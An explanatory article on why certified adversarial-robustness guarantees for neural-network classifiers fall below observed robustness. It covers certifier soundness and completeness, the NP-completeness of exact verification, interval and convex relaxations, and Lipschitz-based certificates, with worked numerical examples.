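# Why certified robustness guarantees are looser than observed robustness, and when that is acceptable

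## What is guaranteed robustness, and how does it differ from observed robustness?

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving the same answer when somebody slightly alters its input. Most of the research concerns classifiers, which are programs that take an input such as a photograph, score each of several possible labels (classes), and answer with the highest-scoring one. In the early 2010s two research groups independently found that tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an input could make accurate classifiers answer wrongly. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the discovery to Battista Biggio's group, who came to it as a security problem, and to Christian Szegedy's, who saw it in image-recognition networks and named such an altered input an *adversarial example*. The alteration is often too small for a person to notice, and the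 input need not be an image. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) describes a recording that people hear as "What is the time?" and that a speech recogniser transcribes as "Cancel my meeting".

Researchers can measure how well a classifier resists this by attacking it and counting the inputs it still classifies correctly, which gives its *observed* robustness. Or they can prove that no change up to a certain size will alter the answer, which gives its *guaranteed*, or *certified*, robustness. The guaranteed figure is usually lower, often by a lot.

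### Measuring a change

Guaranteed and observed robustness are both measured against a *perturbation set*, which contains every altered input the attacker is assumed able to produce. In most of the literature, this set is a ball containing every input within some distance ε of the original. The ball stands in for "changes a person would not notice", and is used largely because distances are easy to reason about mathematically.

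A classifier receives an image as a long list of numbers, several for each pixel, so an alteration δ is a list of amounts to add or subtract. The two most common measures of its size are the ℓ2 norm and the ℓ∞ norm. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared amounts. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single amount. If an attacker changes one number by 3 and another by 4, the change has ℓ2 size 5 and ℓ∞ size 4. For an input of only two numbers, the ℓ2 ball is a disc and the ℓ∞ ball is a square (Li, Xie and Li, 2020, *SoK*).

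An ℓ2 radius of 1.0 and an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 cannot be ranked by comparing the two numbers, because the norms measure size differently. An ℓ2 limit lets the attacker concentrate the whole change in one place or spread it thinly. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) explains that an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 could change one pixel by 255 brightness steps (the full range), ten pixels by 80, a hundred by 25 or a thousand by 8. An ℓ∞ limit of 8 steps allows a change of 8 in every colour value at once. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 such values, and changing them all by 8 steps gives a combined ℓ2 size of roughly 12.

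### Three radii

Take one classifier f and one input x. The distance from x to the nearest input that f classifies differently is the *true robust radius*:

r_true(x) = inf { ‖δ‖ : f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) }

where "inf" means the smallest such size, or the limit that the sizes approach if there is no smallest. For a large neural network this number is usually out of reach. Researchers close in on it from two sides.

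A successful attack gives an upper bound on the distance from an input to the nearest one that changes the model's answer. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), searches for such an input by repeatedly moving the original in the direction that most increases the model's error and pulling it back whenever it leaves the perturbation set. The distance to the nearest answer-changing input found is the *attack radius*. That input proves the model can fail at that distance, but the search may have missed a nearer one. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) reports that the attacks then in use sometimes drastically overestimated the smallest successful change. If the search finds nothing, the model may be robust, or a better search might have succeeded.

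A certificate is a proof that every input within some distance of x, called the *certified radius*, gets the same answer as x. The certified radius is therefore a lower bound on the distance from x to the nearest input that gets a different answer. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) calls this distance the "minimum adversarial distortion" and formally defines lower and upper bounds on it. The paper points out that a lower bound is harder to obtain because it requires an argument about infinitely many inputs, whereas any successful attack supplies an upper bound.

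The three radii always stand in the same order:

r_cert ≤ r_true ≤ r_attack

The reasoning is short. The proof rules out any answer-changing input closer than r_cert, so the nearest one is at least that far away. The attack has produced an answer-changing input at r_attack, so the nearest one is no farther than that. Subtracting the ends gives the gap that anyone comparing the two figures will see:

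r_attack − r_cert = (r_true − r_cert) + (r_attack − r_true)

The first bracket is the certificate's *slack*, the amount by which the certified radius falls below the true one. The second is the attack's slack, the amount by which the radius found by the attack exceeds the true one. Part of the gap may therefore come from a weak attack rather than from the certificate. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) reports attack radii averaging 3.4 times the certified ones, but that ratio alone is not enough to determine how much of the difference comes from each.

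Some published robustness scores have no fixed place in this order. Weng and colleagues' CLEVER score estimates a lower bound on the true radius by sampling how steeply the classifier's outputs change near the input. This estimate can be too high, so it can exceed the true radius.

The same sandwich holds for whole test sets. Fix a radius ε and count the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that meet a further condition:

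certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ observed robust accuracy

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model is proven to classify correctly under every perturbation up to size ε, while observed robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after a fixed set of attacks. Suppose a model has proofs for 600 of 1,000 test images and classifies 750 correctly after every attack. Its true robust accuracy then lies between 60% and 75%, because certified accuracy is a lower bound and observed accuracy is an upper bound. Each of the 150 images in between is either robust but unproven, or vulnerable to a perturbation that the attacks didn't find. Mangal and colleagues stress that observed accuracy depends on when the evaluators did the testing, because next year's attack may break some of those 150 images. A better proof technique may also certify some of them.

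All of this assumes the same model, norm and radius. The certified accuracy of one model can exceed the observed accuracy of another.

### A classifier with no gap

All three radii are equal for a two-class linear classifier. It multiplies each input number by a fixed weight, adds up the products and a constant, and answers according to the sign of the score, w·x + b. With w = (3, 4), b = −5 and the input x = (3, 4), the score is 3·3 + 4·4 − 5 = 20, so the answer is "positive".

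We first compute the certificate. A change δ shifts the score by w·δ, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the size of that shift is at most ‖w‖₂‖δ‖₂. Here ‖w‖₂ = √(9 + 16) = 5. The score starts at 20 and can fall by at most 5 per unit of distance, so no change shorter than 20/5 = 4 can flip the answer.

Now the attack. The fastest way to lower the score is to move directly against w. Four units in that direction subtract (2.4, 3.2) and end at (0.6, 0.8), where the score is 1.8 + 3.2 − 5 = 0, exactly on the boundary between the classes. At 4.01 units the score is −0.05 and the answer has changed. The attack can come as close to 4 as it likes, the proof reaches 4, and the true radius is 4. In general the exact radius is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂, the distance from the input to the boundary. (*Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) adds a qualification: the formula is exact in ideal arithmetic, whereas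 computers round.)

The exact radius still depends on the norm. Under ℓ∞, the attacker can lower both numbers by the full amount at once, which reduces the score by 3 + 4 = 7 per unit, so the exact radius drops to 20/7, or about 2.86.

Slack appears on either side when the certifier or the attacker does a worse job. In the ℓ2 example, a certifier might know only that the score changes by at most 10 per unit of distance. This bound is true but loose, so the proof is valid but certifies a radius of only 20/10 = 2. An attacker who can change only one number at a time does best to lower the second number, which takes 20/4 = 5 units. The true radius is 4, so the certificate accounts for 2 of the gap of 3 and the attack for 1. With a real network, an observer would see the certified radius of 2 and the attack radius of 5 but could not look up the true radius.

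### Sound and complete certifiers

A certifier is a procedure that takes a model, an input and a radius and returns either "certified" or "not certified". It is *sound* if it never certifies an input that is not robust at that radius, and *complete* if it certifies every input that is. Either property is trivial to obtain alone, since a program that always returns "not certified" is sound and one that always returns "certified" is complete. Having both is difficult, and complete methods have trouble with large networks, so most certifiers used in practice are sound but incomplete. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) likewise says that the main families of methods return a conservative lower bound on the true radius.

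If a sound certifier returns "certified", the input is robust. A "not certified" result from an incomplete certifier is inconclusive because, as Li and colleagues note, either the input is not robust or the method is too loose to show that it is. With a complete certifier, the same result means that an adversarial example exists. Li and colleagues also observe that an attack strong enough to find an adversarial example whenever one exists would itself be a complete verifier. Attacks and certifiers give different results in practice because attacks can miss adversarial examples and incomplete certifiers can fail to certify robust inputs.

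Some certifiers are deterministic, while others rely on random sampling and are sound only with a stated probability, such as 99.9%. For the sampling-based ones, the order of the three radii also holds with that probability. A still weaker guarantee holds only on average over many inputs, not for each one. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) proposes a certifier of this kind that takes little compute. It limits how often, over future inputs, the system approves an answer that an attacker has flipped; in one experiment the limit is 5%. This may be a sensible trade-off, but it is not soundness in the sense used here.

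Soundness is a claim about a particular program as well as a theorem. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) reports soundness flaws in both the design and the code of earlier certifiers.

### Where in a model's life the guarantee arises

People use "certified" for three different activities, and Mangal and colleagues separate them by stage.

*Certified training* builds the certificate, or something that makes certification easier, into the training objective. It is meant to produce a model whose robustness a certifier can later prove, but the training alone gives no guarantee for any input.

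*Post-training certification* runs a certifier over a held-out test set and reports the certified accuracy, which is a statement about a population of inputs. Mangal and colleagues prove that, if an attacker can change each input by at most ε, the model's accuracy under attack is never lower than its certified accuracy on unaltered inputs, whatever the attacker's method. The proof assumes that natural inputs from different classes lie at least 2ε apart and that the correct label does not change within ε of a natural input. Under these assumptions, every input that the model classifies correctly with a certificate is still classified correctly under attack, and any other inputs it gets right can only raise its accuracy under attack. To generalize from the test sample to the population, Mangal and colleagues point to Hoeffding's inequality. With 10,000 test inputs, by that inequality, the true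 certified accuracy is at most about 1.5 percentage points below the measured one, at 99% confidence.

*Inference-time certification* runs the certifier on each input a deployed model receives. The system gives its answer if the check succeeds and otherwise abstains or calls a human. The system sees only the input x′, which may already be an attacker's version of some original x, so the certifier examines the ball of radius ε around x′. If the check succeeds and the attacker moved x by at most ε, then x lies inside that ball and the model gives x and x′ the same answer. This works because the distance from x to x′ is the same as the distance from x′ to x. Where distance is not symmetric, the certifier has to check the reverse of the attacker's operation. Zargarbashi and colleagues give the example of an attacker who inserts words into a text, which requires the certifier to consider deletions.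 When the check fails there is no guarantee, and an attacker may provoke failures on purpose to make the system useless.

The last stage must be fast. Mangal and colleagues cite a 2021 competition in which leading methods needed up to five minutes per input to settle as many as 80% of cases on a small network that had not been trained for certification. They conclude that certification is useful mainly when the model has been trained for it.

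A guarantee can be *a priori* in two senses. In the broad sense, it holds before anyone has seen the attack, which is true of every sound certificate and of no observed figure. In the strict sense, engineers impose the property as a design constraint, which the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) distinguishes from verifying a property on the finished model. Its examples of design constraints include a limit on the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can magnify a change in its input. Even with such a limit, only part of the guarantee is known in advance. In the linear example, the factor of 5 follows from the weights alone, but the radius of 4 also depends on the score of 20, which is unknown until the input arrives. The certifier in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks* divides the work the same way, computing the Lipschitz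 bounds once and then checking each output against them.

### Robust and certifiable are separate properties

Robustness is a fact about how a model behaves. Certifiability is a fact about what someone can prove of it. Brau and colleagues insist that the two are logically independent, and they give an example in each direction. A model trained on heavily varied data may be genuinely hard to deceive and yet offer no means of proving it. Its true radii are large, and its certified radii are zero or missing. A linear classifier is the opposite case. Anyone can certify it exactly, but if its inputs lie close to the boundary the certificates are tiny. The classifier above, given the input (1, 0.55), has a score of 0.2 and a certified radius of 0.04. That certificate has no slack whatever. The model really is that fragile there. (Nor does a certificate of any size show that the answer is correct,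 only that it is stable.)

A small certified radius can thus result from a weak proof or a weak model, and the radius alone is not enough to determine which. Running an attack sometimes helps. If the attack succeeds just outside the certified radius, the proof is nearly as tight as possible, and only a different model could have a much larger certified radius.

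## Why does an absolute guarantee force a conservative bound?

A certified radius can never exceed the true one, and with most certifiers it falls short. People often explain the shortfall as the price of certainty. Written out in full, the explanation has three premises:

1. A guarantee covers every alteration in the perturbation set, including those nobody has tried.
2. The certifier has limited knowledge of the model and limited computing time.
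3. When the certifier cannot settle whether an input is robust, soundness obliges it to withhold the certificate.

If all three hold, the certifier will sometimes refuse inputs that are in fact robust, and its figures will come out low.

An absolute guarantee must cover every change an attacker is allowed to make. Suppose the attacker can change each of the roughly 150,000 values in a 224 by 224 pixel colour image by up to 8 brightness steps. Each value then has up to 17 possible settings, so the perturbation set holds about 17^150,000 images, a number with some 185,000 digits. That is too many to test one at a time, so a proof describes a set that contains every output the model could produce for these images and checks the whole set. If that set of outputs also includes some the model cannot produce, the check may fail because of one of them.

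Because a sound certifier can report only what it has proved, its errors are one-sided. Suppose it can establish only that the true radius lies between 2 and 6. A forecaster would guess 4, and many such guesses would be too high about as often as too low. The certifier must return 2, so it can underestimate the radius but never overestimate it. Attack-based testing has the opposite error, because an attack can miss adversarial examples but any it finds are real. More work on the certifier or the attack narrows the gap between the two estimates without changing the direction of either error.

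The argument therefore depends on the certifier having limited knowledge and computation. With full knowledge and unlimited time, it could determine whether each input is robust, so it would never have to withhold a certificate from a robust one.

### The cost of an exact answer

The best-known result on computation concerns networks that alternate weighted sums with layers of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU computes max(0, z), so each unit is either active, passing its input through unchanged, or inactive, returning zero. Once the state of every unit is fixed, the whole network is a linear function, which is easy to certify exactly. But n units can have up to 2^n combinations of states.

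Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that no efficient algorithm handles every case unless P = NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a "yes" can be checked in polynomial time, given the right evidence. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and every other problem in NP can be efficiently translated into it, so a polynomial-time algorithm for one NP-complete problem would make every problem in NP solvable in polynomial time.

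Their theorem concerns whether any input to a given ReLU network satisfies a list of linear conditions on the network's inputs and outputs. In a robustness check, the conditions describe a nearby input for which the network gives a wrong answer, so "yes" means that an adversarial example exists. Anyone can check a "yes" by running the network on the satisfying input, which puts the problem in NP.

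To show that it is as hard as anything in NP, Katz and colleagues translate 3-SAT into it. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃", each with three parts, and the task is to decide whether some setting of the variables to true or false satisfies every clause. The translation writes true as 1 and false as 0, and computes "not x" as 1 − x. For a clause whose three parts have the values q₁, q₂ and q₃, the network computes

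y = 1 − ReLU(1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

If all three parts are false, y = 1 − 1 = 0. If at least one is true, the ReLU's input is zero or negative, so the ReLU returns 0 and y = 1. The network then adds up the clause values, and the output condition requires the total to equal the number of clauses. An input can meet that condition only if the formula has a solution.

Network inputs can be any real number, not just 0 or 1, so Katz and colleagues let each input range from 0 to 1 and add two ReLUs per variable. Together with a further condition on the output, these ReLUs exclude all values except those very close to 0 or 1. The allowed inputs form a box, which is an ℓ∞ ball of radius ½ around its midpoint. Accordingly, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) treat the robustness question as NP-complete in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*.

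A sound and complete certifier returns "not certified" exactly when an adversarial example exists. If one ran in polynomial time on every ReLU network, it could also solve 3-SAT in polynomial time, and P would equal NP. So if P ≠ NP, every sound certifier that runs in polynomial time fails to certify some robust inputs of some networks.

The theorem also helps explain why attacking a network is easier than certifying it. An adversarial example is short evidence that the network is not robust, and a single run of the network confirms it. There is no known form of equally short evidence that can show, in every robust case, that no adversarial example exists. If one existed, NP would equal co-NP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short evidence.

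### Does exact verification have to take exponential time?

Writers on certification often claim more than NP-completeness. Mangal and colleagues call complete methods "exponential by nature", and Salman and colleagues describe exact verifiers as running in exponential time. That is a fair description of how existing programs behave in the worst case, but NP-completeness alone doesn't establish it for every possible program. The usual extra assumption was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that, for some fixed c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on formulas with n variables. Katz and colleagues' translation of 3-SAT into network verification needs about one ReLU per clause and two per variable. An exponential lower bound for 3-SAT would therefore carry over to network verification when the number of clauses grows in proportion to the number of variables.

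In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis with an algorithm that an AI model had found. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the algorithm's running time as 2^O(n log log n / √(log n)), multiplied by a polynomial. The exponent grows more slowly than n, which the hypothesis had ruled out. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a second refutation, found independently by an internal Claude model, with a version in the proof checker Lean. Older statements that exact verification *must* take exponential time can no longer rely on the hypothesis. They may still be true, since Fortnow points out that refuting the hypothesis does not make its consequences false.

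The discovery also does not speed up any verifier. Fortnow notes that the algorithm solves 3-SAT and its close relatives, not NP problems in general. It does not help with the travelling salesman problem, for example, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. A verification query would also need translation, since it involves arithmetic on real-valued weights. Even on 3-SAT, the gain is purely theoretical. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

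P versus NP is still open, and the refutation does not settle it. Three weeks before the refutation, in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), Fortnow judged that an earlier release of several hundred AI-written mathematics papers had brought the question no closer to an answer. The conclusion about polynomial-time certifiers therefore still holds, provided that P and NP differ.

### Interval bounds

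When the exact answer takes too much computation, a certifier can compute an approximation that may understate the network's robustness but never overstates it. The simplest method, called interval bound propagation, computes a range for every number in the network, one layer at a time.

Each input value x_i starts with the range from x_i − ε to x_i + ε. To find the lowest possible value of a weighted sum, the certifier takes the bottom of the range for every term with a positive weight and the top for every term with a negative weight. For the highest value, it does the reverse. If a lies between 1 and 3 and b between 0 and 2, then 2a − b lies between 2·1 − 2 = 0 and 2·3 − 0 = 6. At a ReLU, the certifier replaces any negative end of the range with zero. It repeats these steps up to the output and issues a certificate if the predicted class still has the highest score in the worst case. The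 procedure takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

Every step is sound, because the true values can never leave their ranges. What the ranges lack is any information about how two quantities vary together. A small function shows the effect:

F(x) = 1 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x)

The classifier answers "positive" whenever F(x) is above zero. The two ReLU terms cancel, so F is always 1 and the answer never changes. The true robust radius is therefore infinite, and no attack will succeed.

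With interval bounds at x = 0, the input ranges from −ε to ε, so each ReLU term ranges from 0 to ε. The lowest value of F within these ranges is 1 + 0 − ε = 1 − ε, which is positive only if ε is below 1, so the certifier can guarantee the answer only for changes smaller than 1. F cannot actually fall to 1 − ε, because the first ReLU(x) would have to be 0 while the second was ε, and the two are always equal.

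This network is contrived, but partial cancellations of this kind can happen in every layer of a trained network, where thousands of units depend on the same inputs.

Shared inputs don't always loosen the bound. Katz and colleagues' running example is a tiny network whose output always equals its input, which can be written as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). For x between −ε and ε, each term ranges from 0 to ε, so the calculated bounds on the difference are −ε and ε. These bounds are exact because either term can reach its maximum while the other is zero.

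Any looseness in the bounds can multiply with depth. Suppose a layer turns two numbers (a, b) into (a + b, a − b). Applying it twice gives (2a, 2b), so if a and b are between −1 and 1, the true outputs lie between −2 and 2. But the intervals widen to ±2 after the first layer and ±4 after the second, twice the true width. After twenty such layers, they are 2^10 = 1,024 times too wide. Putting ReLUs between the layers would make no difference if added constants kept every unit active. Salman and colleagues list the same compounding among the sources of looseness in more refined methods, and warn that it can be a problem for very deep networks.

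### Linear relaxations and their limit

A tighter method bounds the output of each ReLU by straight lines that depend on its input, instead of by two fixed numbers. Suppose a unit's input z lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above it. Its output h then satisfies three inequalities:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

These constraints enclose a triangle when plotted against z. The two lower sides are the ReLU itself, and the upper side joins its values at l and u. If the range of z does not cross zero, the unit is always active or always inactive, and the constraints describe it exactly. Since all the constraints are linear, finding the lowest score they allow is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. The method is called a relaxation because the constraints allow points inside the triangle that the real unit can never reach. The minimum over this larger set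 can be lower than the true minimum but never higher, so the certificate is sound.

For F at x = 0, the upper side of the triangle is (x + ε)/2. The worst case puts the first ReLU term as low as the triangle allows and the second as high:

1 + max(0, x) − (x + ε)/2

This lower bound is smallest at x = 0, where it equals 1 − ε/2. It is positive for ε below 2, so the certified radius doubles. The bound is tighter because both terms now depend on the same x, and the first can no longer be 0 when x = ε. But at x = 0 the relaxation still allows the first term to be 0 and the second to be ε/2.

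A certifier can remove the remaining slack by splitting the problem into cases. For x ≥ 0, both units are active and F = 1 + x − x = 1. For x ≤ 0, both are inactive and F = 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. These cases cover every x, so the answer never changes.

| Method | Information kept about the two ReLU terms | Lowest value of F allowed | Certified radius at x = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | The range of each | 1 − ε | 1 |
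| Linear relaxation, full triangle | The range of each and its relation to x | 1 − ε/2 | 2 |
| Splitting into cases | Everything | 1 | Unlimited |

Case splitting is cheap with two units. With hundreds it runs into the 2^n combinations again.

Even the full triangle takes a lot of computation in large networks, because the certifier first needs a range for every unit, and finding the tightest ranges requires solving linear programs for each one. Faster versions keep only one lower line and one upper line per unit and substitute them backwards from the output to the input. The radius they certify can depend on which lower line they use. In F, a lower line parallel to the upper one still gives a radius of 2. The flat line h ≥ 0 is also valid, but it reduces the lower bound on F to 1 − ε and the radius to 1, the same as with plain intervals.

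Salman and colleagues showed that choosing better lines can narrow the gap only up to a limit. They brought the linear methods then in use into one framework, in which the certifier replaces each nonlinear layer separately with a convex region (one without dents or holes) that contains it. The smallest such region for a ReLU is the triangle. Some methods work on the minimization problem directly, while others work on its dual, a companion problem whose solutions give lower bounds on the original minimum. They proved that for ReLUs and many other common units, the best possible result is the same either way. For F that result is 2, and more computing time cannot improve it.

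To find out whether the ceiling matters in practice, Salman and colleagues computed the tightest relaxation for a range of networks, which took more than 22 years of processor time. One network, trained on adversarial examples to classify handwritten digits, had two hidden layers of 100 units each. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, a fast relaxation certified 28.66% of the test images as correctly classified and robust, and the tightest relaxation certified 38.41%. Under the PGD attack, the network still classified 84.14% of the images correctly.

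Some of that difference could come from the attack missing adversarial examples. But an exact solver with a one-hour time limit had already proved 65.63% of the images robust, so at least 27 percentage points of the difference come from the relaxation.

The ceiling applies only to methods that relax each layer separately. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past it with a tighter description of individual units, and its fast algorithm outperforms the strongest method that the ceiling allows. It could not help on F, because each unit there has a single input and the triangle is already the tightest convex description of such a unit on its own. A better certificate would have to treat the two units together. In general, a certifier can keep tightening its bound by adding this kind of information, but according to the paper, the tightest relaxation of an entire network is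 no easier to compute than the exact answer.

### Earlier guarantees rest on less information

Limited information also forces a conservative bound, and faster computers would not change that. A certifier may work from a network's design before training, from the trained weights, or from the weights and a particular input. The less information it has, the more possibilities its bound must cover.

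Write I for everything the certifier knows. The largest radius that it can soundly return is

r(I) = inf { r_true(f, x) : f and x are consistent with I }

that is, the smallest true radius among all the combinations of model and input that the certifier cannot rule out. Each new piece of information removes combinations from the list. The smallest remaining radius can then stay where it was or rise, but it cannot fall. When the certifier knows the model and the input completely, one combination is left and r(I) equals the true radius. Any slack that remains is due to computation.

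A classifier with a single input number makes the order visible. Let its score be

s(x) = ReLU(x) − 5·ReLU(x − 20) − 1

and let it answer "positive" when the score is above zero. The score is flat up to x = 0, rises with slope 1 until x = 20, and then falls with slope −4. At x = 5 the score is 4. The nearest point where it reaches zero is x = 1, so the true radius is 4.

Suppose the engineers decided before training that the slope should never exceed 10 in either direction. Someone who knows only this limit and the score of 4 can certify a radius of 4/10 = 0.4, because a function that falls at the maximum rate would reach zero at that distance.

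We can tell from the trained weights that the steepest slope anywhere is 4, which raises the certified radius to 4/4 = 1. This is the largest radius we can certify from the weights and the score without knowing the input's location, because the score is also 4 at x = 23.75, on the steep side, where the boundary is only 1 away.

Given the location as well, the certifier can check that the slope is 1 everywhere between x = 1 and x = 5, so the certified radius becomes 4, the true value.

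As with the linear classifier, even the design-based figure of 0.4 requires the score at this input, but getting it takes little computation. Brau and colleagues emphasize that a network with a known limit on its slope yields a certificate from a single ordinary run. The randomized smoothing certificate of Cohen and colleagues also relies on partial knowledge. It uses only how often the base classifier predicts each class under noise, so it must hold for the worst classifier that could have produced those frequencies.

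Early guarantees tend to be looser, but they don't have to be. Brau and colleagues describe classifiers whose score equals the distance to the decision boundary, which makes the certificate from the design limit exact. This tendency also applies only to guarantees about the same model. Engineers who choose a proof method before training can shape the network to suit it, so a loose proof about their network may certify more than a tight proof about another. Mangal and colleagues report that the best certified training methods reach substantially higher certified accuracy than post-training certification achieves on adversarially trained networks.

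### The objection from exact verification

Certainty does not by itself make a guarantee loose. The distance formula for a linear classifier and the proof by cases for F are both exact.

Exact proofs are also possible for networks built for practical tasks. Katz and colleagues applied Reluplex, their sound and complete verification program, to 45 prototype networks for an unmanned aircraft collision avoidance system, each with 300 ReLUs. Checking every combination of unit states could require 2^300 cases, or about 10^90. Reluplex instead starts with the linear constraints, repairs violations of the ReLU rule, and splits a unit into two cases only when necessary. Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that a network would never output "clear of conflict" when an intruding aircraft was close and on a collision course. They also proved that small changes to certain inputs could not alter the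 network's advice.

A complete verifier determines whether a model is robust at a fixed radius. Brau and colleagues point out that repeating this check while halving the search range yields a certified radius. If the true radius is between 0 and 1, ten queries locate it to within about 0.001. The lower end of the final range is an absolute guarantee that covers every alteration up to that size, with almost no slack.

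The objection succeeds against the argument in its usual form. Soundness requires only that any error in a certified radius make it too small, so an absolute guarantee does not by itself force a conservative bound. Whether there is an error depends on the limits in the second premise, and one of that premise's two parts is better supported than the other.

The argument about knowledge needs no unproved assumption. A certifier given only a design limit must allow for every network within that limit, even if P = NP. If P ≠ NP, the argument about computation implies that any efficient sound certifier will fail to certify some robust inputs of some networks. This is a worst-case result, and the theorem of Katz and colleagues does not identify those networks or determine how far below the true radius the certified radius must fall. Engineers can also choose networks that are easy to verify. Salman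 and colleagues found that on networks trained with a relaxation as part of the objective, their exact solver finished within its time limit and left no gap between its upper and lower bounds. The argument alone does not determine how much slack a given network's certificate has, so engineers have to measure it.

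## How do Lipschitz constraints give a guarantee, and where are they loose?

The previous section used a limit on the slope to certify a radius for a classifier with a single input number. A Lipschitz constant does the same for a network with many inputs and scores, but the certified radius can be smaller than the true one for several reasons.

### Deriving the certificate

Write F(x) for the list of scores that a network gives to the input x. Its Lipschitz constant under the ℓ2 norm is the smallest L for which

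‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖₂ ≤ L‖δ‖₂

for every input x and every change δ. Suppose class A has the highest score at x, and B is any other class. When the input moves by δ, A's score changes by some amount a and B's by some amount b, so A's lead over B changes by a − b. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of a − b is at most √2·√(a² + b²). The square root of a² + b² cannot exceed the length of the whole change in scores, which is at most L‖δ‖₂. So A's lead shrinks by at most √2·L‖δ‖₂. If m is the margin, A's lead over its closest rival, no class can overtake A until the input has moved by at least

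r_cert = m / (L√2)

If a classifier gives scores of 7, 4 and 1 and has a Lipschitz constant of 2, the margin is 3 and the certified radius is 3/(2 × √2), or about 1.06. An input change of that length can move the score vector by at most 2.12. The smallest move that ties the top two scores also has length 2.12. It lowers the 7 by 1.5 and raises the 4 by 1.5, which leaves both at 5.5.

The systematic review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) and Brau and colleagues both state the theorem for general ℓp norms. Under ℓ∞ the factor is 2 instead of √2, because both scores can then change by the full amount.

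A large margin gives no guarantee without a limit on L. Multiplying every score by 10 also multiplies both the margin and L by 10, so the certified radius stays the same. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. An ordinary network had a margin of 10.2, which fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07 from the image. A network with L of at most 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24, which by the formula corresponds to a margin of only 0.34.

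### Slack from multiplying the layers

Every network built from weighted sums and ReLUs has a finite Lipschitz constant, but computing it exactly is NP-hard (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021, *Pay attention to your loss*). Certifiers therefore use an upper bound. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid one, because if one layer magnifies changes by at most 2 and the next by at most 3, together they magnify changes by at most 6. The constant of a layer that computes Wx + b is the *spectral norm* of W, the largest factor by which W stretches any vector. A ReLU has a constant of 1.

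The product of the layers' spectral norms can be much larger than the network's true Lipschitz constant. Suppose the first layer is diag(2, 0.5), which doubles the first input number and halves the second, and the next layer is diag(0.5, 2), which does the opposite. Together they return the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. But each layer has a spectral norm of 2, so the product bound is 4, and the certified radius is a quarter of what the true constant would give. With a margin of 3, the radius is 0.53 instead of 2.12.

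The bound would be exact if both layers stretched the same change as much as they can. Here the first layer doubles changes to the first number, and the second layer halves them. Ten such pairs in a row leave the input unchanged, but their product bound is 4^10, or more than a million. With a ReLU between the two layers, the pair computes ReLU(x), which has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but the bound is still 4.

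In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) measured how loose the product bound is. They trained networks with the bound built into the training objective, then searched for the steepest change in the scores. The steepest slope they found is a lower bound on the true constant. It was 83% of the product bound on handwritten digits, about 70% on CIFAR-10, and 47% on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The product bounds were therefore at most about 1.2, 1.4 and 2.1 times the true constants. They found that the gap could be orders of magnitude greater for ordinarily trained networks.

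The remaining slack still affected certified accuracy. Leino and colleagues calculated that replacing the product bound with the steepest slope they found would raise it from 58% to 64% on CIFAR-10. That substitution would not be sound, since a better search might find a steeper slope, but it gives an idea of how much a tighter bound could add.

### Slack from the steepest point anywhere

Even the exact constant can be too pessimistic for a particular input, because a global constant has to hold for every pair of possible inputs, including images of pure static that no camera will produce. This is why the steepest slope of the one-number classifier gave a certified radius of only 1, when the true radius was 4.

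A *local* Lipschitz constant covers only the inputs within ε of x, which is all that a certificate at radius ε needs to cover. The exact local constant is also hard to compute, but Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds*, found an upper bound that takes little compute. They first use interval bounds to find a range for every unit's input over the ε-ball around x. If a ReLU's input is never positive in that range, its output is always zero, so they delete that unit's row from the weight matrix before it and its column from the one after it. Deleting rows and columns cannot increase a spectral norm, so the product of the reduced norms is never larger than the global bound.

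They also cap each ReLU at a threshold learned in training, so a unit whose input stays above the threshold also has a constant output. One of their toy networks shows how much this can matter. It has two layers with weight matrix diag(3, 2, 1), each followed by ReLUs capped at 1, and a final layer that sums the three outputs. The global bound is 3 × 3 × √3, or about 15.6.

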